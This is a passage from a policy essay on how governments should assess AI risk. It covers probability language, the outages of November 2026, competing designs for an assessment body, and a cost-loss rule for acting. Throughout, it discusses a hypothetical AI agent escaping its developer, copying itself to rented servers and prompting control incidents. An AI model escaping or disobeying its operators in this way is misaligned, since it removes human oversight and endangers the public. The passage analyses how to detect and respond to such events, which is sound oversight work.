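|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
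| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales don't quite match. An estimate of 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister would probably react differently to each phrase, so allies who write an assessment together should include the number. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, presumably to stop analysts from arguing over whether something is 20% or 21% likely.

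Confidence, as distinct from probability, describes how good the basis for a judgment is. It depends on the number and reliability of the sources and on how well the analysts understand the subject. Suppose one analyst has counted a year of transfers from the data centre and puts the chance of an escape at 30%. Another has had one anonymous phone call and also says 30%. The second analyst should expect to change her estimate tomorrow, and a reader who knows that may prefer to wait a day before doing anything irreversible.

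Under the US directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because people confuse the two. "Likely, with low confidence" sounds like "not very likely", although it means "probably true, based on thin evidence".

The earlier worked example of Bayes' rule gave a probability of 55% if the three reports were independent and about 23% if two of them described the same event. Until the company explains the password, an honest assessment would give that whole range and state low confidence.

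### Nine positions on the origin of COVID-19

In May 2021, President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The unclassified summary, published that August, gave no single answer. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, thought with low confidence that an infected animal had most likely passed the virus to humans. The FBI thought with moderate confidence that the first human infection came from an accident linked to a laboratory. Three agencies couldn't decide.

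The summary was still a single document, because it also stated what the agencies agreed on. They judged that China had not developed the virus as a biological weapon and that Chinese officials hadn't known about it before the outbreak. Most agencies also thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. Policymakers could rely on the first two judgments while knowing that the main question was open.

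Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to read such a document. Five bodies favoured an animal origin, but they had mostly read the same scarce evidence, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent confirmations. By 2023 the Energy Department had changed its view to favour a laboratory accident, with low confidence. The government said the department's reasons differed from those of the FBI, which also favoured a laboratory accident. The two agencies may have had independent arguments for the same conclusion, or each may have found the other's argument unconvincing.

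In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, said with low confidence that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from a laboratory. A director who had long argued for that view had just taken office, but officials said that the review had begun under his predecessor and didn't rest on new intelligence. Outsiders can't tell whether the change of director affected the judgment. Because each agency's position was on record, though, they could see that one agency had changed its view, apparently without new evidence. If the agencies had published only a blended judgment, it would have shifted slightly and outsiders wouldn't have known why.

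The format also has weaknesses. The 2021 summary put "low confidence" and "most likely" in the same sentence, which the directive warns against. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could also quote the agency that gave it.

### Six outages in four working days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, important computer systems failed at six large American organisations. For each failure, one company or agency held the technical evidence, and none could see the others' records.

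Microsoft's email service went down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) relays the company's account of the cause. A fix installed in July had left a hidden defect on servers that route traffic, but the defect did no harm for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, moved its traffic to the same servers. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of service for another reason. The extra load triggered the defect, and more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*.

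The next afternoon, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to control long-distance flights, and the government stopped departures nationwide. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) puts the start at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and the restart at 8:15. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a network device in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later testified that the technician didn't know the fibre-optic line had a fault and forced the change through, flooding the network with signals over a backup copper line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

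The other four said less in public. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) gives the sequence. The table adds what is publicly known about any link to software flaws that AI had found.

| Date | Who lost what | Explanation given | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft: email and other services | July defect, extra traffic, missing capacity | None known |
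| 13 November | FAA: air traffic network | Faulty installation during a move to fibre | Officials reportedly considered one; later testimony blamed the installation |
| 16 November | United Airlines: about 150 flights delayed | Technology failure | None known |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase: some banking services | Software problem | Unconfirmed press report |
| 17 November | Apple: iCloud and Apple Pay | Internal update | None known |
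| 17 November | NSA: classified internal network | Routine maintenance | Yes, according to the Director of National Intelligence |

The NSA's network was fully back on 20 November, according to Báo Mới's *Tháng 11 'bão táp' của hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026).

### "No attack" and "unrelated"

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business on 17 November that he saw no sign of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He traced the NSA's trouble to patches for a flaw in PHP, a language used to run websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). The next day he told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", with the caveat "based on what we know today" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). According to RMF24's *Microsoft,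 Apple, banki i NSA. Dyrektor Wywiadu Narodowego ujawnia przyczyny awarii*, he called his confidence very high.

His colleagues made different claims, though they appeared to agree with him. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% confident that the outages had nothing to do with adversaries' hacking. In the directive's terms, that is a probability of "almost certain", which doesn't indicate how good his evidence was. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said there was no indication of malicious activity in any of the incidents. How much that proves depends on how likely agents were to find traces of it within a few days. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further than any of them and called the incidents completely unrelated.

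Rubio's claim doesn't follow from the others. If six cars crash on an icy morning, each driver made a separate mistake and nobody attacked them, but the crashes are related because the ice made all of them more likely. So at least three hypotheses need testing.

If a coordinated attack had caused several of the failures, investigators should have found traces of an intruder or changes that nobody had ordered, but none has come to light. A skilled attacker might have hidden behind real defects, but he would have had to know about a bug that Microsoft's own tests had missed and a faulty fibre line in Arkansas. The companies' behaviour also counts against an attack. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the device, publicly disputed whose fault the ground stop was, when blaming a foreign hacker would have suited both.

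"Did one actor deliberately cause two or more of these outages?" is a better question for the assessment than "Was the country under attack?" Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026) reports that hackers put malicious code on websites associated with 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, in those same days. The answer to the broader question would therefore have been yes, whatever caused the outages.

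Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, it would be the greatest in the history of the world. Whether he was right depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently and make national news on average once every five working days, the chance of six or more in a given stretch of four working days is about 1 in 5,400. If the average is three every five working days, the chance is about 1 in 28, and a run like this should turn up every year. Nobody seems to have published the actual average. After a nationwide ground stop, editors also report things they would normally ignore, such as 150 late flights at United.

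AI tools find software flaws faster than people did, so organisations rush to install patches, and each patch can break something. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, believes this explains some of the outages, though FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* notes that nobody has established it for all of them. A White House official said much the same on 18 November, according to RMF24. Two unnamed people told Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

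The public evidence for this is weaker than the number of people repeating it suggests. The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has tied to a flaw found by AI, and The Vanguard USA reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, could not establish whether AI had found the flaw. The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress a similar story, but Reuters could not verify it, according to Khaleej Times. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the fix was made in July, and the company's published account doesn't describe a hurried security patch.

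The ground stop shows how such an account can change. In November, officials said one possible cause was the patching of problems found by AI, according to tv3.lt's *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą*. In December, Bedford blamed the failed installation of new equipment.

Haste may still have played a part at the FAA. Khaleej Times reports that Congress had warned that the agency's accelerated modernisation was poorly organised and could cause outages. The same article suggests job cuts as another shared cause, since they had affected the FAA, Microsoft and United, but it found no evidence that they caused anything. So the broad version of the third hypothesis, that organisations were changing their systems faster than they could safely manage, looks plausible for two or three of the six. The narrow version, about flaws found by AI, is supported for one.

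An analyst could test both versions with records of the changes. For each outage she would check who ordered the change, whether a security flaw prompted it, who found the flaw, and whether anyone had cut the testing short. She would also need the number of changes that went well. If organisations installed twice as many patches as a year earlier and the same share failed, failures would double even if no one had become more careless.

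Clayton's own statements tend to support a shared cause. He told the committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing. On 22 November he said that such gaps would continue because of AI model and computing updates (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). That forecast makes sense only if the outages had something in common, because after a pure coincidence one would expect the rate of outages to fall back to normal.

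The difference matters for a body that monitors AI. A security service can close the case once it concludes there was no attack. But if AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them, that is itself a warning sign, and more outages should follow even if nobody attacks.

Another possibility was that an AI system had malfunctioned. Mullin raised it on television, based on what "one guy in the tech industry" had told him, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. The idea wasn't absurd, because the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to the whole country on 10 November, three days before the ground stop (AP's *Questions swirl around FAA’s new SMART AI system*). But SMART only makes recommendations to people, and both the government and the tool's maker denied any link. Microsoft also ruled out AI agents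 in its own case.

Written to the directive's standard on 18 November, from public information alone, an assessment might have read as follows:

> There is almost no chance that one actor deliberately caused two or more of the six outages. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because investigators have not yet established why the air traffic network failed. Hurried patching or upgrading is likely to have contributed to at least two of the outages. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have not seen most of the organisations' change records. One agency sees no support for the second judgment outside the NSA. It would change its view if the records showed that other organisations had shortened their testing.

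Officials with access to secret intelligence might reasonably have claimed more confidence in the first judgment, but they would have found it harder to write "completely unrelated" beside the second.

### A red team that apparently never met

On 18 November, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called on Trump and Clayton to form a red team, a group that argues against the prevailing view. According to The Vanguard USA, he wanted trained intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that the outages were "business as usual" and report to Congress by 1 December. He repeated the call in a Senate speech, which the California radio station KVML carried under the title *Schumer*.

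There is no public sign that Trump or Clayton set up such a team. On the day of the deadline, Bedford described a preliminary analysis of what caused the ground stop to a House subcommittee, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The agency whose network had failed wrote the analysis, which covered one of the six outages.

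Some of the challenge came from other parties. L3Harris had blamed an incompatibility between two kinds of router the day before. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive said the device wasn't a router, that it had worked as L3Harris configured it, and that L3Harris had switched on a feature it didn't need (AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" and said L3Harris still hadn't given his department its logs from the outage (AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*).

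Clayton had given his judgment two weeks earlier. The FBI may have obtained the logs another way, and it is possible to doubt that there was a coordinated attack without seeing every log. But a red team would have asked which records the investigators had seen.

Red teams can also make an assessment worse. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside experts called Team B write a rival estimate of Soviet military strength. Its organisers chose members who already thought the official estimates understated the threat, and much of what they wrote proved exaggerated. When they found no evidence of a particular Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that American intelligence couldn't see. By that reasoning, finding no traces of intruders in November 2026 would have been evidence that the intruders were skilled at hiding. A useful red team needs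 the same files as the main authors, and has to say beforehand what would persuade it that the main authors are right.

### One judgment or several

The case for one agreed judgment is mostly practical. A minister with an hour to decide can't settle a dispute between five agencies, and if each agency publishes its own view, she can pick the one she likes and blame it later. If a joint text with a named author turns out to be wrong, people know whom to ask. Without a joint text in November 2026, cabinet members told the public in less than a week that AI might be responsible, that the incidents were unrelated, and that they came from maintenance. The White House reportedly had Rubio and Clayton take over from Mullin in explaining the incidents.

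Including competing judgments in an assessment protects against mistakes that an agreed text tends to hide. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The public version mentioned only that some unnamed specialists disagreed about the tubes. The dissenters were right, and a Senate inquiry later blamed groupthink, in which analysts stop questioning an assumption because everyone around them shares it.

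Pressure from above is harder to detect. On 16 November, President Trump said of the outages, "It's fine." Clayton, whom the President can dismiss, gave his reassuring judgment the next day. Nothing suggests that he changed it under pressure, and it fits well with what Microsoft and the FAA later published. But an analyst who had found something alarming that Monday would have had to contradict the President, and if she had given way, a single agreed text would not have shown it.

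It seems better to write one document and leave the disagreement in. Each agency would write its probability estimate and reasons before seeing anyone else's, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others. The lead author would then write and sign a main judgment. Any agency could add a dissent, but would have to include its own probability estimate and the evidence for it, which should discourage agencies from dissenting only to protect themselves. If a government publishes a shorter version, it should keep the dissents and the names of the agencies that wrote them.

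Someone also has to check the judgments afterwards. If a body writes "almost no chance" in a hundred assessments, between one and five of those events should happen. If twenty happen, its readers need to know, and they should give more attention to whichever agency kept dissenting.

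## Who should write the assessment

The lead author signs the assessment, and her employer affects which files she can open, how much AI companies will tell her, and what happens to her if she writes something unwelcome. By late 2026, officials and outside experts had proposed five designs: an intelligence-led task force, a White House council, a civilian clearing house, a regulator with its own statute, and no central body.

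### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC; Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Hindustan Times's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also names Vice President JD Vance as a member and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as an outside participant.

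The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that its recommendations are due 120 days after that, which is around 12 February 2027. The recommendations are supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

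Smaller groups do much of the Force's work. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run another group on the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed in September. The Force has also commissioned a study of risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks leads. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

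Michael's task matters most for a joint assessment, because he is designing the system laboratories will use to tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Companies have had mixed messages about whether they must use it. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that around 9 October the Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that made reporting voluntary. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering a mandatory rule, although the Force had reportedly not discussed any new laws or rules at its meeting two days earlier.

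Its latest public step was a meeting on 3 December with six companies that had signed the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor who reads a company's logs could find the signs that government agencies missed in 2026, but none of the listed commitments would require the auditor's findings to be shared with the government.

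The argument for putting Clayton's people in charge is the access they have. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, they can ask the NSA the same day whether a foreign service was involved, and they can show the answer to everyone on the team who has a clearance. An officer who would hesitate to send a secret report to a consumer agency has less reason to hesitate about sending it to Clayton's team. Clayton can also take a warning straight to the President, and Ferguson's agency can demand company records that the Force can't.

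The same position makes the Force hard to watch from outside. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Force also has a second purpose. Trump's announcement gave it the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Suppose the evidence suggested that the leading American laboratory should stop a training run for a month. An analyst whose superiors are responsible for the American lead might well describe that evidence more gently than she otherwise would. The choice of Sacks to lead the risk study raises a similar concern, since he had publicly blamed American difficulties partly on the push for government approval of models. (If his council did report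 serious risks, on the other hand, sceptics would find it harder to dismiss them.)

The Force has no statute either. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and a president who disliked its conclusions could quickly dissolve it. Supporters can answer that somebody has to start before Congress is ready. NCTC's predecessor, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, opened in 2003 on the President's instructions, and Congress passed the law on NCTC the following year.

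That reply addresses the missing statute well, but not the second purpose. Separating the writers from the Force would address it better. The National Intelligence Council, which is part of Clayton's office and wrote part of the COVID-19 assessment, could draft the text under the existing rules on objective analysis, and the Force could read it. Clayton would still be in charge of both. The Force's reported task is also to produce recommendations by February, which is quite different from weighing new reports every week.

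### A council that meets every week

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, designed her council of company experts and security officials around that weekly work. In her Oman Observer article, she asks the council to identify "the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us" and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against each, what remains unknown, and steps to reduce the risk. The White House official who received it could order more tests, convene an emergency response or go to the President.

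The council's main advantage is that the people who built the models would take part. In the hypothetical week, somebody had to phone the company to learn that "build 7" and "Preview 2" were the same model. An engineer at the council could have said so as soon as she saw the two names.

The question is a good remedy for officials' habit of dismissing whatever hasn't yet hurt anyone, but a frightening and plausible story can still be improbable. A story with five steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, has about a 17% chance of happening. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it can't be more probable. The council would need to assign a probability to the whole story before deciding what to do about it.

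A weekly meeting is also slow. A report that arrives at a random moment waits three and a half days on average, which is longer than the intrusion at Hugging Face took. Easterly's official could call an emergency meeting, but someone would have to be on duty to notice the emergency.

Most critics will object that companies would help to judge themselves. Months before Easterly's article, the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials on vetting models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that a group designed with the companies under review couldn't be independent enough. The same is true of the council. If an OpenAI agent has misbehaved, OpenAI's expert knows most about it and has the strongest reason to prefer an innocent explanation. If she is sent out of the room, her competitors remain, and they may exaggerate the danger to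 hurt a rival or play it down because their own agents could be next. She may also keep quiet about an embarrassing near-miss in front of them.

Easterly could reply that companies can give evidence without taking part in the judgment. Their engineers would explain the logs in the first hour and then leave, and officials would write the assessment. Bank examiners work roughly this way, so the arrangement is at least feasible.

 

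It does require officials who can tell when an engineer's answer is evasive, and the government has few of them.

### A civilian clearing house

O'Brien and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which a "finder" reports a model's dangerous ability to a coordinator, who alerts the "defenders". Suppose a university biologist, the finder, discovers that a newly released model can correct the mistakes in a hazardous laboratory procedure. She sends her evidence to the coordinator, whose staff check whether it is credible, look for similar reports and decide who needs to see it. They might choose the health department, the Energy Department's laboratories and the model's developer. These defenders repeat the test, then act, for instance by adding a safeguard to the model or by asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to watch for certain orders. A developer can be both a finder and a defender.

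The scheme had a voluntary route for reports and a compulsory one, which relied on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and a Commerce rule that would have required quarterly reports never took effect. The voluntary route and CAISI both survived. The coordinator can therefore still exist, but developers can again withhold the reports they would least like to send.

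Of the five designs, a clearing house has the best chance of hearing about a problem early, because its coordinator can't fine anyone, has no use for a dangerous ability, and passes on only what a defender needs. An academic or a worried employee might talk to such an office more readily than to a spy agency.

But the coordinator handles reports one at a time and would have forwarded none of the three in the hypothetical week. The scheme also covers models' capabilities, whereas most of the trouble in 2026 came from agents' actions. O'Brien and colleagues could fairly reply that the coordinator could also accept incident reports and hire analysts to compare them. But it would then be a joint assessment body, and it would need the clearances and secret files it was designed to do without. It would also be the government's second clearing house, after the Treasury's Gold Eagle. Sara Ann Brackett,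 one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues), already expected Gold Eagle to cause confusion.

### Whether the NSA or CAISSI should test models

Whoever writes the assessment will rely on test results, and the government spent much of 2026 deciding who should produce them. One option in May, according to Hatheway, was for the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence to oversee the review of new models. *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (Gökmen, 2026) described another, in which the Pentagon would evaluate models used by federal, state and local governments. The June order largely settled the question in the NSA's favour for hacking tests.

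There are good reasons to choose the NSA. It employs professional hackers, can test a model against techniques nobody else knows about, and can keep a dangerous result from leaking. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

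CAISSI's supporters can point out that hacking is only one of the dangers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent finished its task may miss a huge mistake along the way, so they need to read every step. That skill matters a great deal for control incidents, and people who are good at breaking into networks may not have it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy. A model that finds them quickly helps American intelligence even though it endangers American hospitals. Jen Roberts, another expert in the collection by Brookie and colleagues, expected the June order to give the United States an offensive advantage.

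The disagreement is partly about secrecy. The White House didn't plan to publish its framework for evaluating models, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* sets out the arguments on both sides. The case against secrecy is that governments don't use secret tests for cars or medicines, and that secret tests do little to inspire confidence. The case for it is that nobody yet has a test that could certify a model as safe, and that the evaluations mainly give the government early knowledge of new hacking skills, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a much weaker one for concealing that a model failed a test of whether it obeys its operator.

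Openness would once have been CAISSI's best argument for writing the assessment. But it has stopped publishing its evaluations, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could alter or mute its findings, while others think the connection might bring it more money. Unless CAISSI resumes publishing, the choice is between two secretive testers, one of which has far more staff.

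The NSA could test hacking with its classified methods, while CAISSI could test the other dangers and read the transcripts of control incidents. Both would send their results to the assessment's author. She should probably not be one of the testers, since she has to judge how much to trust each test.

### A regulator with a statute

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can only recommend laws. Because it approached AI through human rights, the regulator it proposed would presumably also deal with discrimination and surveillance, and escaped agents would be one of many issues it handled.

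The European Union already has a similar body, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can investigate the makers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*US considers Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop in the summer. An independent body would vet models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for stockbrokers. AI companies and banks would help to set the standards, so the plan shares some of the weakness of Easterly's council. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration in October for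 mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing.

A regulator's main advantage is that companies have to answer its questions. It could have required OpenAI to give the answer it refused to give two members of Congress after the Hugging Face incident. A regulator's powers would also be set in statute, so they wouldn't depend on one official's support, and companies could challenge its decisions in court, which they may welcome. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, but without a published standard they had little on which to base a challenge.

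California's and the EU's AI laws were both in force at the time of the Hugging Face incident, but as worded, neither required anyone outside OpenAI to investigate it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to Californian officials, the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation.

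Legislators could fix both gaps, as supporters of a regulator would say, but that may take years. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new US Congress. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, who wants stronger rules, thinks a full AI law would struggle to get those votes but sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might get them.

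A regulator also has a conflict of interest. If it approved a company's safety plan in March, its staff may be reluctant to write in June that the company has lost control of an agent. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so its investigators can criticise the aviation regulator. An AI statute could likewise give one office the power to demand records and another the job of writing the assessment.

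### No centre

In the remaining design, each agency judges the dangers in its own field and exchanges records with the others, but no one writes a joint assessment. Parts of this already exist. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force and keep its investigations from conflicting. If the Treasury, CISA and the other agencies each had such an office, they could settle most questions by phone. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with, and agencies could keep one without agreeing on what it means.

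The best argument for leaving the assessment with separate agencies is that they make different mistakes. Suppose a single centre misses 20% of real dangers, while each of five separate agencies misses 60%. If the agencies' mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same danger only about 8% of the time. A president who wanted to suppress a warning would also have to silence five agencies instead of one.

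This would produce more false alarms. If the centre and each of the five agencies wrongly raise the alarm in 5% of innocent cases, and the agencies do so independently, at least one agency will raise a false alarm in about 23% of those cases, compared with 5% for the centre. All five agencies are also likely to miss the dangers that matter most here, which leave only a faint sign with each agency, as in the hypothetical week.

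Governments using this design could form a temporary team whenever two records match, led by the agency that made the earlier entry. That could work well for events but would do little for slow trends, because no single match reveals them. After the outages of November 2026, for instance, somebody needed to ask whether organisations in general were installing patches too fast, but that wasn't the responsibility of the aviation agency, the NSA or any bank regulator.

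### The five designs compared

| Design | Access to secrets | Company trust | Technical skill | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | High | Mixed; the rules on reporting are unclear | Strong on hacking | Low; the President can dismiss the chair | High | To the President |
| Weekly council | High for cleared members | Fairly high, except in front of rivals | Highest | Low; companies have a stake | Weekly, faster in an emergency | One named official |
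| Clearing house | Low without cleared staff | Probably the highest | Depends on its budget | Medium | Fast at forwarding, slower at comparing | To a department and Congress |
| Statutory regulator | Low unless the law provides it | Lower, since it can punish | Medium; it competes with companies for staff | High if the law protects its head | Years to create | To legislators and courts |
| No centre | Each agency has its own | Varies | High within each field | High taken together | Fast within an agency, slow between them | Weak, because five agencies share the blame |

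The column on trust is supported by the least evidence. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which suggests at least one company is comfortable with a civilian tester. But a company might favour a small civilian tester because such a tester is the least able to cause it trouble.

These designs can be combined, since they mostly do different jobs. A regulator can obtain records, a clearing house can sort them, and Easterly's accountable official, who could be added to any of the other designs, would read the assessment. A reasonable combination would be a small civilian unit, established by its own statute, that writes the assessment, uses intelligence officers on loan, and can ask a regulator to demand missing records. Britain's JTAC keeps its independence inside MI5, which suggests that the unit's rules matter more than where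 it is housed. Until Congress passes such a law, the National Intelligence Council could write the assessment, with CAISSI staff on loan and a right for every agency to dissent.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Experiments could settle some of the arguments above. To test whether companies would tell a civilian office more than they tell the NSA, the government could let them choose where to report their near-misses for six months, then have the new external auditors count how many went unreported. Officials could give the NSA and CAISSI the same ten models and see which dangers each one missed. They could also have two teams assess the same 20 cases, one with secret files and one without. If the team without them did nearly as well, the argument for an intelligence-led body would be much weaker.

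Such experiments wouldn't settle every disagreement. Suppose everyone accepted that a secret assessor would miss 10 of every 100 real dangers and an open one would miss 15, because companies and spies would tell the open one less. Some people might still choose the secret assessor for the five extra warnings, while others might choose the open one because citizens could see what their government knew and object to what it did. People who agree on the facts could also disagree about how many false alarms are worth one real warning, and about whether an elected president or an official the president can't dismiss should have the final say on what the public hears.

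The American lead in AI raises both a factual question and a question of values. The factual question is whether staying ahead makes a catastrophe less likely, because the leader has time to be careful, or more likely, because nobody dares to slow down. How much an American government should value the lead for its own sake is a question of values, and Australians may see it differently.

Toh's complaint is also mostly about values, although critics often support it with predictions. He thinks officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. Even if the secret assessments were always accurate, he could still say that the people affected had a right to know the reasons.

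## When an assessment should lead to action

An official who reads that the chance of a lost agent is 23%, or 55%, still has to decide what to do. The fifth premise is that the assessment would change such decisions. Waiting is sometimes the right response to a warning, so a leader's decision to wait is not always evidence against the premise. A fair test needs a way to tell when waiting is right.

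### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have recommended a simple rule for this since at least the 1950s. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to heat her orchard or risk the crop. If she heats it, she pays the cost, C, whatever the weather does. If she doesn't, she loses an amount L with probability p, which comes to p × L on average. Heating is therefore worthwhile when C is less than p × L, or in other words:

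act if p > C ÷ L

L includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If half the crop would die even with the heaters on, she should leave that half out of L.

The table applies the rule to two invented actions against the AI company in the hypothetical week. In "further testing", the institute's engineers examine the model and its logs. The "emergency restriction" takes the model out of service for some weeks.

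| Action | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act above | Average saving at 23% | Average saving at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | $2 million | $10 million | 20% | $2.3 million, so act | $5.5 million, so act |
| Emergency restriction | $50 million | $100 million | 50% | $23 million, so don't | $55 million, so act |

The lower figure, which treats two of the three reports as one event, justifies only testing. The higher figure justifies both testing and the restriction if they prevent different losses. If the restriction would also prevent the $10 million loss, the official should count that loss only once.

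Both figures rely on guessed likelihood ratios, but the official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the 20% and 50% thresholds. For the restriction, that depends largely on whether the password belonged to the program that made the transfers. Calling the company to ask about the password would probably help more than spending another week refining the ratios.

### Actions that fail and losses without limit

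The table assumes that each action works. If the restriction prevents the loss only 60% of the time, it saves $60 million on average when the danger is real, and the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. At a probability of 55%, the restriction would have to work at least 91% of the time to be worth its cost. That success rate would be hard to reach, because switching off the original agent would not stop any copy already running on rented servers abroad. Testing also prevents losses only if somebody acts on the results.

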